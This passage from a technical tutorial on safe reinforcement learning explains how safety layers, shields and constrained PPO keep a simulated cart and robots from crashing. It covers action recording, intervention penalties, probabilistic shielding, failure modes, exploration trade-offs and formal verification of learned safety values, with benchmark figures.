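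The layer guarantees safety only up to its planning horizon, which was 0.8 s in the traffic test, and only if other drivers obey the traffic rules. For a lasting guarantee, Kochdumper and colleagues recommend that every plan end in a safe stop, or that a separate emergency planner take over when the layer finds no safe plan.

### What PPO should record

When the layer changes an action during training, the implementation must specify whether to store the proposed action or the executed one for PPO's update. For example, suppose the policy proposes accelerating with probability 0.6, coasting with 0.3 and braking with 0.1, and the layer replaces accelerating with full braking. When the policy proposes accelerating, the cart brakes.

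**Recording the proposed action.** The software stores "accelerate" with its probability of 0.6, together with the reward the cart received for braking. PPO's ratio starts at 1, as it should. The safety layer in effect becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns what happens when it proposes accelerating there. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a neural network as the safety layer, uses this method. It computes PPO's ratios from the proposed actions and the returns from the rewards received with the layer on. The task reward contains no safety term.

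**Recording the executed action with the proposal's probability** is an easy bug to introduce, because the software has already stored the proposal's probability, 0.6, by the time the safety layer acts. PPO then divides the policy's probability of braking, 0.1, by 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.17 before any learning. If the advantage is positive, the sample has a sixth of its proper weight. If the advantage is negative, the ratio is already below the clipping limit of 0.8, so the sample has no effect and the policy can't learn from it that braking was bad.

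If the executed action is recorded with the policy's probability for that action, the ratio starts at 1, but the data no longer come from the policy. The cart brakes in 70% of cases, while the policy would brake in 10%, so braking gets seven times too much weight in the update. The problem is worse with continuous actions. If the policy is a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², full braking lies seven standard deviations from the mean. For advantages of equal size, a sample that far out produces a gradient for the mean seven times as large as a sample one standard deviation away. If the advantage of full braking is negative, the update pushes the policy towards even harder acceleration.

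An implementation can also record both the proposed and the executed action, usually with a penalty on the proposal. Off-policy methods such as SAC can learn from executed actions without these problems because they do not assume the data come from the current policy.

With masking, the proposed and executed actions are the same, but the software has to apply the same mask when collecting data and when updating the policy. If it stores a masked probability of 0.75 for coasting and later compares this with the unmasked probability of 0.3, PPO's probability ratio starts at 0.4 instead of 1.

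Recording proposals also has a weakness. Projection changes proposals of 0.5 and 2 m/s² to the same action, 0.48, so the reward doesn't distinguish the nearly safe proposal from the one that was far from safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. It also occurs if the designer makes the projection layer part of the policy network and trains through it, because a small change to an unsafe proposal may not change the executed action, and the gradient in that direction is then zero.

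### The 2022 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared the corrections and the recording methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They used five algorithms, including PPO with discrete and with continuous actions, and ten seeds for each. All the layers used the same precomputed set of safe states.

No agent with a safety layer violated the constraints. On the quadrotor task, agents without a layer still violated them after training converged. Averaged over the algorithms, random replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and changed fewer actions. Adding a constant penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and outperformed the average agent trained without a layer.

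The pendulum results show clearly what recording can do to PPO. The table gives the average reward under projection, where 0 is perfect, and the share of steps at which the layer changed the action, over 30 test episodes:

| Algorithm | Proposed action recorded | Executed action recorded |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.06, 0% | −1.14, 76% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.15, 3% | −0.52, 28% |
| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.07, 0% | −0.07, 0% |

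The quadrotor results are more mixed. Averaged over all five algorithms, recording executed actions improved results with projection and worsened them with replacement, probably because a replacement action tends to be further from any action the policy would have chosen. It clearly slowed learning for PPO with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the intervention penalty where possible and recording executed actions only for off-policy methods.

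Both benchmark tasks reward the agent for staying near an equilibrium well inside the safe set, so a good policy hardly needs the layer. But the cart has to drive up to a loading mark near the wall, so its reward encourages it to move towards the boundary. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which correction works best for the cart.

### Penalising interventions

A penalty encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself. It can be constant or, as *Safety Filtering While Training* describes, proportional to the size of the correction. A proportional penalty also removes action aliasing, because a proposal of 2 m/s² then receives a much larger penalty than one of 0.5 m/s².

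Thumm and colleagues found a constant penalty much harder to set than Krasowski and colleagues did. In a task where a robot has to press buttons among moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention made no difference, but at 0.1 the agent put avoiding interventions before the task and performed far worse. If the cart gets a reward of 1 for reaching the loading mark and triggers 20 interventions on the way, a penalty of 0.01 subtracts only 0.2, so the trip is still worthwhile. A penalty of 0.1 subtracts 2, so the cart does better by staying away unless it learns to approach more gently.

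The software can change risky actions before they lead to an emergency stop. When the policy chooses an action, the software checks whether the robot can safely complete the whole motion and then stop. If the check fails, *proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes, while *proactive projection* looks for a nearby target the robot can reach safely. The safety layer keeps running throughout, so a mistake in these steps cannot cause a collision.

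They tested this with PPO on a simulated six-joint arm reaching for targets next to a moving person. With the ordinary layer, emergency stops interrupted 2.5% of the steps, and up to 7.5% early in training. Both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement had no effect on task performance, and projection lowered it slightly. On navigation tasks in Safety Gym, projection worked much better than replacement, which often failed to find a random action that passed the safety check.

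The reduction counts only emergency stops, not the changes that the proactive methods also make to actions. These methods make the robot move more smoothly, which matters for people and hardware, but fewer emergency stops don't show that the policy itself has become safer.

Thumm and colleagues also treated each emergency stop as a cost and trained PPO with a PID multiplier to limit the total. In the arm task, this never produced a policy that both performed well and needed few stops, even after extensive tuning. But in the button task, the multiplier greatly reduced presses of the wrong button, which the layer could not prevent. A cost budget seems a sensible addition for rules that the layer cannot enforce and that do little harm when broken.

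### Shields for random dynamics

If the dynamics are random, the layer may have to limit the probability of a violation instead of ruling it out. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PPO-shield. It adds to the state an allowance $q$, the highest probability of ever entering the hazard that the agent may still accept. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses the allowance it will have in each possible next state. Two rules restrict the choice:

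- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed $q$.
- No allowance may be lower than the risk that even the safest policy would face in that state.

Suppose the agent has an allowance of 1%. An action leads with probability 0.9 to a state where it can certainly stay safe, and with probability 0.1 to a state where the best policy still fails 5% of the time. The agent can take this action if it sets its allowance to 5% in the dangerous state and 0.55% in the other, since $0.1 \times 5\% + 0.9 \times 0.55\% \approx 1\%$. If an action carries a 1.5% risk even if the agent follows the best policy afterwards, the agent can't choose it with certainty, but it can choose it with probability two thirds and a completely safe action otherwise.

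The first rule keeps the total risk within the original limit, and the second ensures that a permitted action always exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying these rules stays within the limit during and after training. The proof requires an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. Ordinary value iteration approaches that risk from below, so stopping it early would make states seem safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound.

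The tests of PPO-shield covered a data-buffer task, several grid worlds and a version of Pacman, with limits between 0.1% and 5%. PPO-shield stayed within its limit throughout training in all of them. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn the constraints, but neither achieved a good reward in every task.

The main requirement is a complete model of everything that affects safety. The Pacman model could leave out the coins, but it still had over 100,000 states. For the cart's position and speed, 100,000 states would give a fine grid of about 316 by 316 points. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the same number would give fewer than seven points per variable.

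*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library for using a simpler kind of shield in ordinary training code. The user supplies a model and a risk threshold. The library calculates the risk of each action in each state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, and rejects actions above the threshold. It can pass the result to MaskablePPO, a version of PPO with masking, or replace unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. Replacement works with any algorithm, though Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias learning.

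In one test, an agent had to cross tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Over five runs, MaskablePPO with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned a high reward early and had only a few violations. PPO without a shield eventually reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In another test, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and the shield assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

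TempestPy's threshold applies to each decision separately and does not shrink as the agent takes risks. If an agent takes 100 actions that each carry a 1% risk of immediate failure, every action passes a 1% threshold, but the agent has a 63% chance of failing. PPO-shield prevents this because each risk uses up part of the allowance. TempestPy is easier to use, but a designer who needs a limit per episode must set a much lower threshold. TempestPy also stores every state explicitly, so it only works for small models.

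### How safety layers fail

**Chattering** occurs when a layer switches rapidly between the policy and the fallback at the boundary of the safe set. Suppose the cart's layer uses a cautious braking estimate of 1.5 m/s², while the real brakes deliver 2. The policy's chosen action is to coast, and the cart reaches the layer's boundary at 5.33 metres and 4 m/s. Full braking then slows the cart more than the layer's estimate predicts, so after three steps coasting passes the safety check again. The layer allows one step of coasting, brakes for three more, and so on. The brakes release every 0.4 s, which is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the hardware. A simple remedy is to keep the fallback active until the cart has regained a fixed margin, such as half a metre.

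The layer may find no safe action because none exists, as with the cart at 3 metres and 4 m/s, or because its predictions are too cautious. Rounding errors can also cause this. At 4.5 metres and 4 m/s, an acceleration of 0.48 m/s² is safe, but 0.49 leaves the cart a millimetre less than it needs to stop. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors often left projection without a solution. This is one reason they advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists.

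A layer that keeps its last verified plan can fall back on it. TempestPy has no such plan and uses the least risky actions instead. That is reasonable in a state where no action is safe, but the original guarantee no longer applies there.

Projection took 0.14 s on the racing car, which would be too long for the cart's control period of 0.1 s. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reserving a fixed time for the calculation, predicting where the system could be when that time is up, and planning from there. If the result is still late, the system continues with the previous safe plan or performs an emergency manoeuvre.

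This makes the layer intervene earlier. Suppose the cart is coasting at the 4.5-metre mark when its layer starts a 0.1 s calculation. When the new action takes effect, the cart is at 4.1 metres and has to brake at about 1.5 m/s² or more. A layer that ignored the delay would still classify coasting as safe.

A policy that always proposes full acceleration can rely on the layer to keep it from hitting the wall, if the layer replaces unsafe actions with full braking. Starting 4.5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, the cart brakes for eight steps, accelerates for one, and then brakes until it stops at the wall. Without the layer, the same policy hits the wall at 5.8 m/s. If PPO records the policy's proposed actions and there is no penalty for unsafe proposals, training does little to improve the policy.

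In practice, an agent can rely heavily on its safety layer. Kochdumper and colleagues took a quadrotor agent from earlier work on another safety layer and flew it through 100 simulated tunnels. Their own layer and the earlier one each had to intervene in 5,078 of 5,760 steps, or 88%.

Some methods gradually remove the safety layer during training so that the policy learns to act safely without it. *Safety Filtering While Training* evaluates the finished system with the layer on. Near a hazard, keeping the layer on is better because removing it also removes the safety guarantee. Running the policy in simulation with the layer off is still useful, since the crash rate indicates how dangerous a sensor fault or software failure in the layer would be.

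## Exploration against constraint satisfaction

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows their results, and near a hazard some of these trials end in a crash. Engineers need to evaluate violations during training, learning speed, and the quality of the final policy separately, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. Accepting many crashes for a better final policy makes sense in simulation, where they do no physical damage, but on a real robot the violations during training may matter most.

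### How PPO's random actions cross the boundary

The standard deviation of PPO's Gaussian sets how far its actions spread around the preferred one. At 4.5 metres from the wall and 4 m/s, the cart stays recoverable only if it accelerates at no more than 0.48 m/s². Suppose the policy prefers to coast, which is safe here, and has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². About 17% of its samples are then above 0.48. A safety layer has to override them, and without a layer each one makes a crash certain. Less noise helps a great deal, but the agent then learns more slowly:

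| Standard deviation (m/s²) | Unsafe samples | Data needed, relative to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 32% | a quarter |
| 0.5 | 17% | the same |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 6 times |
| 0.1 | fewer than one in a million | 25 times |

The last column is a rough calculation. PPO learns whether to brake harder by comparing sampled actions with slightly more braking to those with slightly less. If the samples are 2.5 times closer together, the difference in reward between them shrinks by about the same factor, while the randomness in the rest of the episode stays the same. PPO then needs about 6 times (2.5²) as much data to detect the difference.

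Noise also weakens emergency braking. Suppose the policy's mean action is −2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the actuator limits braking to 2 m/s². Half the sampled actions brake too weakly, so average braking falls to 1.8 m/s² and the cart needs about 4.4 metres to stop from 4 m/s instead of 4. A policy that has learned to avoid the wall will therefore brake early enough to allow for its own noise. The extra 0.4 metres is unnecessary if the engineer switches the noise off at deployment.

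CRAX, the large benchmark from 2026, shows how much reward an agent can lose by exploring too little. Tomilin and colleagues varied the entropy coefficient, the weight of PPO's bonus for staying random, on the easiest level of three tasks. Each cell gives the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and then its cost, for a budget of 25:

| Task | No bonus | 0.005 (default) | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 31.8, 23.3 | 33.9, 23.8 | 36.4, 24.9 |
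| Block pushing | 4.7, 24.6 | 25.3, 24.6 | 70.1, 25.0 |
| Reaching arm | 11.8, 32.0 | 38.0, 25.6 | 117.3, 24.3 |

Removing the bonus mainly lowered the reward. It did not make the policies noticeably safer, because the multiplier adjusts until the cost is close to the budget, and on the arm task the cost even ended above the budget. These are averages over only three seeds, so the effect sizes are uncertain. More randomness can also lower the reward. FOCOPS, the trust-region method, earned 53.5 on block pushing with no bonus and 29.3 with a coefficient of 0.02.

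A sensible compromise is to let the standard deviation depend on the state, as the CRAX policies do. The policy can then explore widely when the cart is 60 metres from the wall and act almost deterministically at 5 metres. But it still has to learn where to reduce the standard deviation, so this does little to prevent crashes early in training.

### Violations under a constrained objective

A budget in PPO's objective applies to the final policy. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four methods exceeded the budget during training, on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They averaged the excess over training and divided it by the budget. With a budget of 25, a policy that has a cost of 150 for the first tenth of training and stays below 25 afterwards scores $0.1 \times 125/25 = 0.5$.

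P3O, which penalises only the excess over the budget, learned fastest on average but also had the most violations on nearly every task where violations occurred. On the humanoid task with a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the budget. Training lasted 500 million steps, in episodes of up to 2,000 steps, so the total excess was more than 6 million units of cost. PPO with a PID multiplier had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any.

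Final results don't show these differences. On the humanoid task, all four methods met the budget at the end, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout. It did so largely because it failed to learn the task. Its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the block-pushing and circle-driving tasks, every method clearly exceeded the budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the agent first has to discover which behaviour is unsafe.

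A tighter budget can greatly reduce the agent's reward. On the hardest levels, agents often struggled to find a good policy because most of their exploration ended in violations.

Training on easier versions of a task first can help. When Tomilin and colleagues split the same amount of training across the three difficulty levels, the final results improved on a walking task with hazards along the path and on one with a low ceiling. Results on a reaching task improved for every method except the PID multiplier, but results on a navigation task did not improve. Starting from a policy trained with plain PPO and no constraints was riskier, and on the reaching task every method except FOCOPS ended over budget.

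Including reachability in the objective doesn't prevent violations during training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, RCRL, which constrains the safety value, causes more violations early in training because it explores the boundary of the recoverable set instead of staying well inside it. For example, an early safety critic might estimate that the cart, moving at 4 m/s, can still stop if it starts braking 3.5 metres from the wall. The policy then learns to brake at that distance and the cart hits the wall. Training on these crashes moves the critic's estimate of the boundary further out.

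A formula with a wide margin avoids many of those crashes, but it can make the final policy useless. In the quadcopter experiment described earlier, the control barrier function led to no violations, but the quadcopter only flew back and forth. RCRL's early violations seem an acceptable tradeoff in simulation. For training on real systems, Yu and colleagues suggest adding a model of the dynamics.

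### Bounding the number of failures

An older method limits failures during training without any model. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic that deliberately overestimates the probability of failure. The agent samples an action and, if the critic's estimate is above a threshold, samples again, up to 100 times. If no sample passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

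The threshold is $(1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V_C)$, where $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability and $\hat V_C$ is the failure rate measured in the previous batch. If $\chi$ is 3%, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 1% of the previous batch's episodes failed, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.02%. If 4% failed, the threshold is negative, so the agent always takes the least risky action it has sampled.

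The paper proves that after each update, with high probability, the chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $B$ is the worst-case error term from CPO's guarantee, and $\Delta$ is how much the critic overestimates the risk. The overestimate is meant to cancel $B$. With the values used for CPO earlier, $B$ is about 1,400, so $\Delta$ would have to be about 14. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so the bound is useful only if $B$ is much smaller, for instance because each update changes the policy less.

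A second theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the permitted probability of failure shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the time step, the total grows at most with the square root of the number of steps. Training for 100 times as many steps then raises the bound about tenfold.

On five simulated tasks, including a robot arm pushing a block and a four-legged robot learning to walk, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better task reward. Stricter thresholds led to fewer failures and slower learning, but failures still occurred at a threshold of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

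Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that an agent cannot avoid all failures if its only information about danger is a failure signal. If the cart has only a bumper switch, it cannot distinguish the wall from open track until it hits the wall. An agent that must never fail therefore needs other information, such as a model, a distance sensor or a tested fallback controller.

### Why a perfect layer costs no final reward

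A safety layer can use such information from the first step. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that an agent can do as well as the best policy that never violates the constraint if it trains with a perfect layer and keeps the same layer at deployment. This result contradicts many researchers' assumption that overriding an agent's actions must limit what it can learn.

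A perfect layer replaces every action that would leave the recoverable set and changes nothing else. The proof treats it as part of the environment:

1. Whatever the agent proposes, the executed action keeps it in the recoverable set. An agent that starts there never leaves, however bad its policy is.
2. The environment and the layer together are still an ordinary MDP. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges here, provided its usual conditions hold, including enough exploration.
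3. The agent can still execute every safe action by proposing it, and it can't execute any other. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the layer executes when the agent proposes $a$, then for any value function $V$

$$\max_{a}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\} = \max_{a\text{ safe}}\Big\{r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

The left side is the Bellman update with the layer, where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. The right side is the update for an agent that may choose only safe actions. At 4.5 metres and 4 m/s, both sides describe a choice among accelerations from −2 to 0.48 m/s². Both updates are contractions, so they have the same single solution, and the best achievable reward from each recoverable state is the same in both cases. A policy within a small amount of the optimum with the layer is also within that amount of the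 best safe policy.

The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- Every training episode starts inside the recoverable set. A cart that starts at 3 metres and 4 m/s will crash with any layer.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the layer do not change. Wearing brakes violate this assumption, and so does a layer that is still learning.
- The layer is perfect. For the cart, the formula $v^2/4 \le x$ makes this possible, but a learned value or a cautious braking estimate does not.

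The result concerns the end of training, so it doesn't cover how long learning takes. Convergence also depends on the algorithm, and PPO with neural networks isn't generally guaranteed to reach the best policy.

A changing environment is a particular problem when another agent is learning too. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, note that the theorem does not apply directly to competition, because each player's reward and safety depend on the opponent's strategy. They extend it to two-player games with perfect layers. If neither player can improve by changing its strategy in the game with the layers, neither can improve by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. This holds only if both players commit to acting safely, which an engineer can't assume of every person near a robot.

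### How the theorem fares in experiments

Oh and colleagues tested their result on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a wheeled robot. In one, the robot drove to a goal between four pillars. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. They compared two layers, using five seeds for each. The first simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback controller for up to 100 steps and checked whether the robot could stop. The second looked up a learned safety value.

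The layer that simulated the fallback had no violations in any run. The layer that used the learned value had some, because the value was not exact, but it had fewer than either baseline. The baselines were CPO and ordinary SAC, in which a violation ended the episode. On the goal task, both layers led to about the same final return as ordinary SAC. On the circle task, the simulated fallback led to a clearly higher return than any other method.

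The layer also sped up learning on the circle task, where fast driving often takes an untrained robot into the wall. It prevented those crashes, so more of the data came from useful driving. It made little difference to learning speed on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles.

The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on the other. Oh and colleagues had first trained the fallback controller and the safety value for 2 million steps, during which the robot almost certainly crashed many times. The layer could also predict the robot's motion with the benchmark's own simulator, whereas a model of a real robot always has some error.

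The agents behind these layers used SAC, not PPO. For PPO, there is better evidence in *FAITH*, which includes a test on a double integrator. Its position had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. Like the cart's loading mark, this reward draws the agent towards the hazard. The table gives the average return and the share of safe episodes among those that began in a recoverable state:

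| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller, for reference | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact layer | −219.4 | 100% |
| PPO trained with FAITH's learned layer | −220.6 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a cruder, cautious layer | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| PPO trained with a cruder, permissive layer | −187.5 | 0% |
| PPO not trained through the learned layer | −230.5 | 97.5% |

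With the exact layer, PPO came within 0.03 of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The two cruder layers ignored the limit on acceleration, so one was too strict and the other failed to prevent violations. The last row shows that a policy loses reward if it has not adapted to the overrides, which is why the layer should be active during training. On a circle-driving task, the return was 19.2 when the policy was trained with the layer and 9.0 when it was trained without it, although the second figure varied widely between seeds.

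Wu and colleagues also trained PPO with a fixed layer, for four-legged robots that compete to reach each other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their robots won more simulated games than robots trained with eight other safe reinforcement-learning methods, and they also did well on hardware against a human opponent. The double integrator still tests the theorem more cleanly, because a grid or formula can show how close the layer is to perfect.

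### When a layer slows learning or blocks the task

A safety layer can speed up training or slow it down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster convergence and higher reward for a drifting car. PPO-shield, a method from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues that gives the agent a risk allowance, learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO on most of their tasks.

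PPO-shield learned much more slowly than plain PPO on the bridge-crossing tasks. The agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid with lava in the middle, and each move had a 4% chance of going in a random direction. Plain PPO quickly learned to go straight towards the goal, past the lava. PPO-shield had to keep its risk below 1%, so it needed to find a longer route over a bridge or around the lava. It may also learn more slowly because the agent has to choose allowances as well as moves.

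Plain PPO solved an easier problem by ignoring the danger, so this isn't a fair comparison of learning speed. PPO-shield still needed at most 100,000 steps on every task. If the safe route is long and hard to find, a layer keeps the agent alive while it searches, but the designer may have to guide the search, for example with a small reward for progress along the detour.

Overly cautious layers cause more lasting harm, because no amount of training can make up for actions that the agent is never allowed to take. Suppose the cart starts at rest 20 metres from the wall and has to stop right in front of it. The fastest trip depends on the braking that the layer assumes:

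| Braking assumed by the layer | Highest speed allowed on the way | Fastest trip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (correct) | 6.3 m/s | 6.3 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5.9 m/s | 6.8 s |
| 1 m/s² | 5.2 m/s | 7.7 s |

If the reward falls slightly with each second of travel, the cautious layers reduce it only a little. But if the cart earns its reward only by arriving within 7 seconds, every successful trip passes through states that the third layer blocks. PPO then never receives the reward, and its learning curve looks the same as a badly tuned agent's. Before tuning PPO, an engineer should check that some sequence of permitted actions reaches the goal, for example by running a simple hand-written controller through the layer in simulation.

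### Learning about danger without meeting it

A good safety layer keeps dangerous states out of the training data, so a policy trained with it may never learn to avoid them. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), a SAC policy trained with such a layer collided without it in 98.3% of episodes with three agents and four obstacles, and in every episode with 16 agents. Adding a training term that made the policy imitate a controller with the layer on eliminated collisions in the original setting and reduced them to between 2% and 13% of episodes with 16 agents.

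*CBF-RL* (2025) describes a similar problem. Policies trained with only a layer learned quickly and stayed safe, but did markedly worse when it was removed. Policies trained with both a layer and a safety term in the reward could still reach the goal without the layer. Adding the safety term therefore seems worthwhile even if the engineer plans to keep the layer on, because it provides some protection if the layer fails.

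The same gap affects layers that learn from data, because they need examples of the failures they are meant to prevent in order to become accurate. To place the cart's boundary at 4 metres, a learned layer needs examples of carts that started braking at 3.9 metres and crashed. An early version that always brakes at 5 metres collects no evidence that 4.5 would have been enough, while one that brakes at 3.5 metres gets evidence that this is too late only when the cart crashes.

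Several recent methods deal with this by collecting failures on purpose. *CrossSafe* (2026), a layer for several kinds of robot, starts with 500 recorded runs that include collisions. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing the extra share of failure examples from the layer's training data made failures more frequent.

*FAITH* stores old unsafe and near-boundary steps so that its layer does not forget them as the policy improves. It also runs the fallback controller part of the time so that the safety critic has data on what the fallback does. Without these fallback runs, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 84% on the double integrator, with very large differences between seeds, and from 100% to 98% on the circle task.

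Collecting failures in simulation is the right solution for most robots. But the layer then learns the simulator's boundary, which is too close to the wall if the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones. The humanoid critics of Chen and colleagues missed far more lost states on the real robot than in simulation, which shows how large such errors can be. Varying the simulated brakes and training the layer for the worst of them reduces this risk but makes the layer more cautious.

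### If real-world training may not fail even once

A cost budget is not enough in this case, even if it is zero, because PPO needs violations in its data before it can learn to avoid them. A layer that is still learning has the same weakness. The safety of the first real run has to come from information that exists before the run begins. For the cart, an engineer could proceed like this:

1. **Do the dangerous learning in simulation.** Let PPO and any learned safety value crash there as often as necessary, with varied brakes, delays and sensor errors.
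2. **Measure the real system away from the hazard.** Test full braking on open track from several speeds. If the weakest stop averages 1.8 m/s², design the layer for 1.5 to leave room for wear.
3. **Build the layer from these measurements and a tested fallback.** A learned value can still make the layer stricter, but it should never be able to approve an action that the braking check rejects.
4. **Start each run well inside the recoverable set, with little noise.** The layer prevents the crashes, and low noise keeps it from having to intervene all the time.
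5. **Relax the layer only after new measurements.** A long run without crashes may only mean that the cart never came near the boundary.

The engineer can also train the agent with an imaginary wall 10 metres in front of the real one. The cart brakes the same way everywhere on a level track, so the agent learns the same stopping distances. A cart that crosses the imaginary wall at 5 m/s still has room to stop before the real one, even if its brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s². The agent and a learned layer get real examples of failure without any damage. This method doesn't work if conditions change near the hazard, for instance if the floor by the real wall is wet, or if the danger lies in the contact itself.

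Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a similar condition for random dynamics. With PPO-shield, the risk of violations can exceed the agreed limit only while the data for calculating each state's risk are being collected. A policy already known to be safe even when it sometimes takes random actions can collect those data without exceeding the limit.

Without a trustworthy bound on the dynamics or a working fallback, the agent should not explore on the real system. The engineer can still train a policy in simulation and deploy it with fixed weights and no exploration noise, but its safety depends entirely on how well the simulator matches the real machine.

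## Testing the agent and judging its guarantee

Engineers call agents safe on very different grounds. For one cart the evidence may be an average cost below the budget, and for another a proof that its safety layer always leaves room to stop. The table lists the main kinds of guarantee from weakest to strongest:

| Guarantee | What it tells you | What must be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
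| Expected cost in the limit of training | The average cost ends up within the budget | Training converges, and the cost signal covers the hazard | Fix the policy and measure its undiscounted cost over many episodes and seeds |
| Measured violation rate | At a stated confidence, the failure rate is below a stated number | Test episodes are independent and resemble real use, and nothing changes after the test | Count the episodes with any violation and calculate the confidence limit |
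| Learned safety value | An estimate of which states are recoverable | Errors near the boundary are small, and the agent uses the fallback that the value describes | Run that fallback from states just inside the learned boundary |
| Verified safety value | Formal: every approved state stays safe. Statistical: all but a stated share do | The model matches the real system. For a statistical result, the sampled states must also resemble those the agent meets | Compare the model's predictions with measured motion, and verify again after any retraining |
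| Set-based layer with a bounded model | No violation from any start that passes the check | Brakes, sensors, delays and obstacles stay within their bounds, the fallback ends in a state that stays safe, and the layer finishes on time | Measure each bound, and log whether the system ever leaves the predicted set |

A guarantee about expected cost is the weakest because it describes an idealised training process rather than the policy that training actually produced. Even CPO's bound on a single update, at ordinary settings, was higher than any cost the agent could incur.

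Guarantees based on a model can be much stronger, but they hold only as far as the model matches the real system. An engineer who has a proof still needs to test the agent, because the measured violation rate is the only entry in the table that comes from running the whole system, including whatever the designer forgot to model.

Some of these conditions are easy to check. In the earlier set-based example, the cart was moving at 3.9 to 4.1 m/s, and the layer predicted at most 3.95 m/s after one step of full braking. Suppose the sensor then reads 4.1 m/s, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. The cart must still be moving at 4.0 m/s or more, so the brakes have delivered at most 1 m/s², less than the minimum of 1.5 m/s² used in the prediction. Logging the predicted and measured speeds at every step can reveal worn brakes long before a crash.

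The conditions for a learned value are harder to check. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state them for a method that learns from recorded data. The method starts with all states outside the hazard and repeatedly removes those from which the recorded behaviour has too small a chance of staying in the remaining set. They prove that only recoverable states remain if the dynamics are deterministic and the network never overestimates that chance by as much as the removal threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the condition fails if the network estimates a 6% chance for even one unrecoverable state. The method met its average-cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks, but no finite test can show that the network's error is small at every state.

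### Proving that a learned value is correct

A formal proof covers every state in a region, including those that no test would reach. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe how to obtain one for a learned value $\hat V$ and a fixed fallback controller. Two conditions have to hold for every state with $\hat V(s) \le 0$:

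1. The state is outside the hazard, so $h(s) \le 0$.
2. One step of the fallback leads to a state $s'$ with $\hat V(s') \le 0$.

If both hold, the fallback can keep the system safe forever from every approved state.

Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a network's value for the cart is 0.3 too low everywhere, so $\hat V = v^2/4 - x - 0.3$. Full braking keeps $\hat V$ constant, so the second condition holds. But a cart standing 0.1 metres inside the wall has $\hat V = -0.2$, which violates the first. If the network instead predicts $-x$, the first condition holds but the second fails, because a cart 0.3 metres from the wall at 4 m/s is inside it one step later.

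Engineers usually check the conditions using networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is made of linear pieces, so a solver for *mixed-integer linear programs* can give each unit a yes-or-no variable and search for a state that violates a condition. If it finds one, training continues on this counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the value is verified. Two layers of 32 units have up to $2^{64}$ on-off combinations, so the method is practical only because the solver can rule out most of them in large groups.

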